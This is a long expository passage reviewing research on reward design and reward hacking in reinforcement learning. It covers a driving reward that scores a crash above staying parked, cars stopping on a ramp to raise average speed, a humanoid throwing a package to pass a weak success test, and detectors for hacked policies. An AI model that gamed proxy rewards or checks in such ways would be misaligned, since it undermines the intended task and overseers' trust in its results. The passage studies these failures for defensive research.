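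| Training method | Steps over the arms' action-rate limit, in simulation | Return for following speed commands, in simulation | Arms' action rate on the real robot (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness penalty | 6.20% | 39.02 | Not tested |
| Stronger smoothness penalties | 0.18% | 36.02 | 0.25 |
| The same limits for arms and legs | 1.43% | 34.17 | 0.27 |
| Separate limits for arms and legs | 0.12% | 35.00 | 0.10 |

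Separate limits for the arms and legs made the real robot's arms much steadier, but in simulation the stronger penalties had already almost eliminated violations, with a slightly higher return. With either method, smoother motion somewhat reduced accuracy in following commands. Constraints alone can't explain the improvement, because the policy with one set of limits was no steadier on the real robot than the one with penalties. Much of the gain probably came from treating the arms and legs differently. A reward with separate penalties could do that too, but Panchal and colleagues didn't test one.

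They chose the limits by hand from measurements of an existing policy, and the method itself needed tuning. When the robot began losing rewards at 50% of a limit instead of 70%, training collapsed, and the arms exceeded their action-rate limit on 4% of steps.

Designers can also base a limit on a mistaken idea of good movement. Chane-Sane and colleagues required their four-legged robot to keep its body level, among other style rules. But the robot has to tilt to climb, so when the rules always applied, the real robot cleared 34% of the obstacles in its tests. When they applied only on flat ground, it cleared 79%.

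Limits don't prevent behaviour that the designer hasn't thought to exclude. Bora's waist was twisted 45 degrees, exactly the joint's limit, so it would have satisfied a constraint on the joint's range.

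## Rewards written by experts and by language models

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of 24 experienced practitioners reported designing their latest reward by trial and error. When the researchers watched 30 people design a reward this way, more than half submitted one that was wrong for the task. Language models can now write and adjust rewards, but they still need a measure of which reward is better, and that measure can also be wrong.

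### Thirty experts and a simple task

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

The task uses a small grid instead of a robot. Food is in one corner and water in another, and an agent has 200 steps, of which it should spend as few as possible hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

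All the available algorithms could learn from a sparse reward of 1 for every step without hunger, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of the participants added it. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under the submitted reward was as good as the best policy under the sparse reward for 83% of submissions, compared with only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

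One participant chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only one of the two, and 1 for neither. As a ranking of the four states this is quite sensible. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 a step without ever eating. Compared with that, a trip to the food gains 0.5 for each step the agent is fed and not thirsty, and loses 0.55 for each step it is hungry and thirsty. A rough calculation for the smaller of the two grids shows when the trip is worthwhile:

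| | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty | 73% | 39% |
| Average steps fed and not thirsty, per trip | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Average steps hungry and thirsty, per trip | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Points gained over staying at the water | +1.6 | −2.0 |

This agrees with the best policies that Booth and colleagues computed. The reward works in the easy layout, but in the hard layout the agent earns the most reward by staying at the water and remaining hungry.

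Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and overlooking this was also the problem with the circling bicycle's reward.

### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

A reward can also be right for the task but suit only the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that the participants had tried, all valid in the easy layouts, and trained four algorithms on each. For each algorithm, they ranked the rewards by how long the agent stayed fed. The correlation between rankings (1 if identical, about 0 if unrelated) was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. In a repeat test of one reward, the agent was fed for about 28 of the 200 steps with the DDQN algorithm and about 3 with A2C.

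The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Twenty-two of them had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their criterion is easy to meet because the rejected reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms. The test also left out the participant's own settings. The submitted reward may have been the best one for those settings, and the bonus encouraged participants to choose on that basis.

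Overfitting a reward to one algorithm is a problem for published comparisons. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then tests another on the same reward gives the first an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and score the results, and another to help the algorithm learn.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Researchers rarely publish how they arrived at a reward, but others can check the reward without training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail, mostly with their authors' help. All eight groups that described their design process used trial and error. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as reward for keeping to the middle of the lane or overtaking other cars.

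Their check takes two drives that almost anyone would rank the same way and adds up the reward for each. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashing matters less.)

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 points for a total wreck, and up to 2 points each for driving onto the pavement and into the opposite lane. For a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h, Knox and colleagues get these totals:

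| | Progress | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this reward, setting off always scores higher than staying parked, even if a crash is certain. The crash penalty would have to be about 501 points before staying parked scored higher. A trained car would not necessarily crash when it could arrive safely, since arriving safely scores twice as much as crashing, but the fault matters when safe arrival is uncertain.

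The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. Suppose a fraction $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crashes}},$$

where each $G$ is the undiscounted return of that drive. One of the two rewards, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20, arriving earns 0.8, crashing halfway earns −10.1 and staying put earns −1. So

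$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835.$$

The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that rate amounts to a crash every 110 metres. With a collision penalty of $C$, the break-even number of safe crossings per crash is $(C - 0.9)/1.8$. A designer who wanted a million safe crossings for every crash would need a penalty of about 1.8 million points, but the penalty in this reward is 10. By the researchers' rough estimates, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

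A car trained with such a penalty might never learn to drive, much as the arm in the button task learned to leave the button alone. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Their calculations leave out discounting, which was used for training in nearly all the papers, so the calculations show what the reward as written favours better than they predict what the cars would do.

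Knox and colleagues didn't find any spectacular loopholes in these papers, such as a reward that let cars collect points by circling. They suspect that the designers had seen any such behaviour during trial and error and changed the rewards to stop it. But a designer who watches a few successful drives won't notice that the penalty for a crash is too small.

### Trial and error with a language model

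Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the trial and error to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The simulator trains a policy on each one, and a separate function, $F$, scores the policies. In the two-handed manipulation tasks, $F$ only checks whether the robot completed the task.
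3. The program picks the reward whose policy scored highest. It also lists how $F$ and each term of that reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 uses the list to write 16 new versions of the best reward, and the process repeats.

Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches, or 400 rewards, per task. Writing 16 rewards at a time protects against faulty code. If half of GPT-4's attempts failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 1 in 65,536. The statistics on each term help because $F$ alone does not show why a reward failed. For instance, if one term barely changes during training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

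Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed the benchmarks' own expert-written rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka's rewards, with a training schedule that increased the difficulty, to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which they describe as a first. They used $F$ both to select Eureka's rewards and to judge them, which gave those rewards some advantage in the comparison, but the training settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards.

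Selecting by $F$ also means that nobody has to check whether each term makes sense. The paper prints an example reward for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation. During the search, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object at a speed $v$ above 0.5. As printed, it subtracts

$$0.2\,e^{-5(v - 0.5)}.$$

| Speed of rotation | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

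The penalty is largest just above the limit and almost disappears at high speed, so it does little to discourage fast spinning. A person reading the code might well notice this, but the search would not detect it as long as the policy still turned the object to the right orientation.

### Pushing a package or throwing it

The same weakness can affect the whole behaviour. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid was meant to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. This counted as a success because the benchmark checks only whether the package arrives.

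The paper is less clear about the benchmark's own human-written reward. A figure caption describes it as also succeeding, with the humanoid kicking or throwing the package, but in the main text the humanoid reaches the package and fails to deliver it. Human-written rewards succeeded 8% of the time on average across four humanoid tasks.

Lee and colleagues kept Eureka's loop but used GPT-5, which can interpret video, to evaluate the results. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, it scores recordings of every policy from 0 to 1 on each subtask and explains the scores. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code.

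In the package task, an early policy pushed the box to the target by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 noted that the hands were barely touching the box. The reward for hand contact had averaged the values for the two hands, so 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other would give 0.5. The revision took the smaller value, 0.1 in this example, and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by that value. Miller and colleagues' gate for carrying a person works much the same way.

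To measure how well the final behaviour matched the instruction, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated videos on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1. For the package task, the new method scored 0.68, Eureka 0.28 and the human-written reward 0.08. The averages for the two groups of tasks were:

| Source of the reward | Match, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Match, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
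|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Watching the videos made little difference on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it greatly improved the match with the instruction but not the success rate. When Lee and colleagues added the parts of their method to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, the video analysis made by far the biggest difference, raising the match score from 0.35 to 0.82.

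The comparison puts the human-written rewards at a disadvantage. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions until Lee and colleagues wrote them, so whoever designed the original package reward had never seen the requirement to stay in contact. Eureka received the instruction, but its search selected rewards using a success test that left out most of it.

Trying more rewards doesn't prevent unintended behaviour, and can make it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reward in ten produces a robot that throws a package and the rest produce one that pushes it, and that throwing gets the package to the target slightly more often. A designer who tries one reward has a 10% chance of getting a robot that throws. If a program tries 16 independent rewards and keeps the one with the most successes, the chance is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. With 80, it is over 99.9%.

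Replacing the success test with GPT-5's evaluation gives a clearly better proxy in this case. But the search now selects for any behaviour that GPT-5 evaluates favourably on video, even if it is wrong. GPT-4.1's ratings provide some check, though a second model may miss the same things, such as a weak grip or a hand hidden behind the box. Lee and colleagues list imperfect visual reasoning about details as a limitation. They also note that rewards for early subtasks can interfere with later ones. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it, just as the Lego arm's reward for holding a brick could discourage stacking.

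### False alarms about reward hacking

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards, mostly for grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one case the model gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting them and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The model also made basic coding mistakes, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

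Wang and colleagues trained briefly on each reward and sent the results back to the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to three revisions. If the average return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the feedback included a warning about reward hacking. The model also had a general list of mistakes to avoid. The table gives success rates on two of the tasks.

| How the reward was made | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
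|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using training statistics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using statistics and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using statistics, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of common mistakes seems to account for much of the gain. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same detailed guidance from the start, the coding mistakes disappeared, and revision no longer produced a statistically significant improvement in any of six comparisons across three language models.

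The warning gave a false alarm in every round on HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no test for success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when returns reached about 2,000, and reported this as reward hacking. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. HalfCheetah's average return was 2,040 with these revisions and 2,190 without any, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Replacing the rule with one that tracked whether returns were rising stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. On Hopper, training longer with the default reward worked better than revising it. The default reward reached 882, compared with 525 for the revised rewards with the same total number of attempts.

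A high return with a low success rate is a reasonable sign of reward hacking only if the success test works. Checking for this pattern would also miss the thrown package, where the return and the success rate were both high.

### Comparing a reward with the designer's ranking

A designer who can't write down a good reward may still be able to tell good behaviour from bad. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the reward's. In its simplest form, it goes through every pair and computes

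$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In driving, a sensible person would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. CARLA's reward orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its coefficient is $(2 - 1)/3$, or 0.33. The junction reward orders all three correctly and has a coefficient of 1, although it allows a crash on nearly one trip in six.

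The metric can detect this if the designer also ranks distributions of trajectories. Suppose the designer adds a car that crashes on one trip in ten and ranks it below staying parked. Under the junction reward, that car averages $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 10.1 = -0.29$, which is higher than the parked car's −1. The reward now misorders one of the six pairs, and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

So a high coefficient means only that the reward agrees with the designer on the listed examples. If nobody thinks of throwing the package, no pair will test for it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* acknowledges that the result also depends on the accuracy of the person's stated preferences.

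Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient to test rewards written by Gemini 3 for managing a pandemic, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. An extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced no better match than no description. They got better results by having language models propose the features and then fitting the weights to comparisons between imagined outcomes. They evaluated the rewards on 500 trajectories from policies at various stages of training on the correct reward. These trajectories include many clumsy attempts at the right behaviour, but they may not include the strange behaviour that a wrong reward would produce.

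### Reading the reward as evidence

The methods so far try to improve the reward before the robot acts on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer has only grass and dirt in mind, so the reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

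The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If $w^*$ stands for the true weights and $\tilde{w}$ for the written ones, the probability of the designer writing $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average count of what the robot encounters in training when it follows the written reward, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true weights from the written reward.

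There was no lava in training, so its count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The true weight of lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was before it saw the written reward.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points per square. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the detour takes 10 steps:

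| | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava. It takes the detour only if it plans cautiously, for example by comparing the routes' worst cases, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning. In their grid world, the robot avoided lava even when the designer had built no lava detector and it had to work from raw sensor data. But a cautious robot may also avoid harmless things it hasn't seen before.

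The study of the 30 experts gives the central assumption some support. Many of their rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, as one would expect if the designers had only the easy cases in mind. But the method can't correct a reward that already fails in training. If the humanoid throws the package in the training simulator, the method treats throwing as evidence of what the designer wants.

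Later methods gather more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method combines them into an estimate of the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for new environments in which the current reward is likely to cause trouble, so that the designer can revise it before the robot encounters them. In simulated tests with an artificial designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

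## Simulated traffic trained on deliberately wrong rewards

Designers usually change a reward as soon as they see it fail, so they rarely see how a more capable policy would have behaved under it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately wrong rewards, trained policies of varying capability on them, and scored the policies with a separate ground-truth reward. For five of the nine rewards, more capable policies got lower ground-truth scores, and the drop was abrupt in four of those cases.

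### Stopping on the on-ramp

The clearest case comes from a traffic simulator in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A policy drives the rest by setting their accelerations, which makes this a continuous control task. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

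The intended objective is a short commute without much acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which sounds similar. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reuse the task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and list the weights. Both rewards also have terms for acceleration and the distance between cars, with the same weights in both, so they differ only in the first term, which is commute time in one and average speed in the other.

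Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the on-ramp and left it there. The highway cars no longer had to make room, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and the simulation lasts ten minutes. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 15 metres a second. If they don't, the highway cars drive at 18. These figures are invented:

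| | Average speed | Average time to travel 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| All cars merge | 15.0 m/s | 67 s |
| One car stays on the ramp | 17.1 m/s | 81 s |
| Four cars stay on the ramp | 15.0 m/s | 146 s |

With up to three cars stuck, blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging. A stopped car's speed counts as zero however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing until the simulation ends.

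### Nine wrong rewards

Some of the other proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Did the ground-truth reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
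| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of social distancing in a simulated city. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But they imposed strict rules while few people were visibly ill, which the ground-truth reward penalizes as politically damaging.

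In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall.

Riverraid is an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better and earned points by passing more checkpoints, so the wrong reward did no harm. A few policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

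### Four ways to make a policy more capable

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. Larger networks aren't always more capable, so the researchers also tried three other changes, each in a single task:

| What they increased | Task | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
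| Testing for infections, which gives the policy better information | Pandemic | No clear change | Fell slightly |
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |

Only longer training made the proxy reward rise while the ground truth fell. This happened with the reward for smooth movement, which had been classed as harmless in the comparison of network sizes. In the other two tasks, more capable policies earned about the same proxy reward but happened to behave worse by the ground truth.

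Behaviour can change abruptly even when capability grows gradually, because training favours the highest-scoring strategy it can find. In the invented traffic example, a network that discovers blocking raises the average speed by 14%, and a compromise such as stopping halfway through a merge would probably score worse than either merging or blocking. Pan and colleagues found these shifts on plots of reward against network size and then watched the policies on either side, so the evidence that the shifts are abrupt is visual rather than statistical.

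HalfCheetah, a well-known benchmark robot, has changed just as suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2021 in which the robot learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred simply because the proxies had little to do with the objectives. They ran 30 trajectories with a policy from the first 1% of training and 30 with the policy that had earned the most proxy reward. The correlation between proxy and ground-truth reward was lower for the trained policy but usually still strongly positive, even in tasks where the ground-truth reward fell. The exception was the task that rewarded average speed instead of commute time, where the correlation was negative.

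### Detecting a bad policy without the right reward

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad policies without access to the ground-truth reward. They gave the program one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked. At regular intervals, the program measured the difference between the probabilities that the trusted and suspect policies gave to each possible action in the same situation. It then scored the suspect policy by the average or the range of these differences.

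The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, one of two measures of difference the researchers tried.

| Task | Policies (bad ones) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 57% |
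| Merging, average speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 55% | 71% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 60% | 88% |

Every detector tested scored below 60% on at least one task. The average difference was little better than guessing for the proxy that led cars to block the ramp. The samples are also small. The 81% in the first row means the detector ordered 17 of 21 possible pairs correctly.

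A second measure, the F1 score, makes the detectors look better than they are. It combines the share of bad policies that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are right. In the first task, flagging all ten policies would give

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 7}{10 + 7} \approx 0.82,$$

and 0.82 is also the best score that any of the detectors achieved there.

The labels are also open to doubt, because "problematic" doesn't always seem to mean that a policy hacked its reward. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic by comparing its ground-truth reward with that of other policies. Two of the five detection tasks use traffic rewards with wrong weights. The study lists only two such rewards, and one of them caused no drop in ground-truth reward. Yet most of the policies in both tasks are labelled problematic.

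### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, no matter how good the training gets. They call two rewards hackable if some policy scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The ground-truth reward gives 1 point for each room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The two rewards never rank any two of the eight possible sets of rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The ground-truth reward ranks these the other way round, so the pair becomes hackable.

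The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy and the ground-truth reward can disagree about which policy is better. For example, one policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher (0.6 points to 0), but the ground-truth reward scores the second higher (1 to 0.6).

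Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens over the set of all stochastic policies, with two exceptions: one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or both rewards rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception.)

The reason is that return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

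where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times, with discounting, that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward is therefore a fixed direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy's return measures how far it lies in that direction. When a policy can adjust its probabilities slightly in any way, its visit counts can move in every direction that the physics allows.

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be arrows of length 1 pointing in the directions of the two rewards, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect. If the angle between them is $\theta$, a small step along $u_1 - u_2$ changes the two returns in proportion to

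$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = 1 - \cos\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = -(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The first return rises and the second falls unless $\theta$ is zero, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping, which the bicycle task needed, is one such case because it adds only to the part of the return that is the same for every policy.

Restricting the policies to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. If the list of policies is finite, every reward has another that is unhackable with it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Any reward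 that isn't constant along a line rises in one direction, so two such rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

The 2026 paper also applies the idea to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality, and exploitability is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies here too. Even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee an interesting exception for simulators, though.

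These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they apply only loosely to a car with continuous acceleration. They also address whether hacking is possible rather than whether training will produce it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, and four of the nine deliberately wrong proxy rewards did no harm as the networks grew.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

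In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too strict because realistic proxies almost never achieve it. They start instead from a reference policy, such as ordinary driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the ground-truth reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on that proxy earns less ground-truth reward than the reference policy.

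In the traffic task, the reference policy is a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. Under this policy, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes because cars rarely park on an on-ramp. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the same proxy, but they measured it on whole trajectories from their own policies, and the correlation depends on which policy controls the cars.

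Let $P$ be a policy's gain over the reference policy in proxy reward and $G$ its gain in ground-truth reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If the correlation is $r$, then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It is zero if both policies reach the same states and take the same actions in them equally often.

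To prove the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues split the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised ground-truth reward plus a remainder, which has variance $1 - r^2$ under the reference policy. A policy can raise the proxy by increasing the remainder without improving the ground-truth reward, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that increase to $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$. If $P$ exceeds this limit, at least some of the gain is real.

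The same inequality limits $P$ to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of the largest proxy gain possible for that amount of change. This fraction rises from 60% at $r = 0.8$ to 95% at $r = 0.3$. In some tasks, no policy makes the bound positive even though some policy improves both rewards. Maximising the bound then leaves the reference policy unchanged, which avoids hacking but also prevents any improvement.

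In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They estimate the divergence with a discriminator, much like the one that compared a robot's movements with a dog's. Developers who train language models on human feedback more often use another measure, the KL divergence, which is more lenient towards rare situations. Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a situation that the reference policy seldom encounters:

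| Time the reference policy spends there | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 249 | 2.8 |

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares the policies' actions or the situations those actions lead to. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of stopping for good at each step, and the new policy has a 1% chance. Their action probabilities are almost the same, but over the 270 steps of a traffic run, the reference policy has about a 3% chance of stopping and the new one about 93%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in action probabilities alone can't, in general, guarantee an improvement.

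They tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic and glucose tasks. The table shows the median ground-truth reward in thousands, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
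| Trained on the ground-truth reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy did about 25 times worse than the reference policy. Either penalty prevented this. Comparing actions alone worked almost as well in the traffic task but not in the glucose task, because giving slightly too little insulin at each step adds up to dangerous blood sugar levels.

These are the results for the best of several penalty weights, which the researchers selected using the ground-truth reward. A designer who had that reward wouldn't need a proxy. Liu and colleagues therefore select settings by how well a policy does under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. They also train against that worst case, and their calculation gives a different bound:

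$$G \ge rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

At $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $P = 0.9$, the earlier bound guarantees a gain of 0.38 and the newer one guarantees 0.46. Both are positive only when $P$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$, so the newer bound guarantees larger gains in the same cases.

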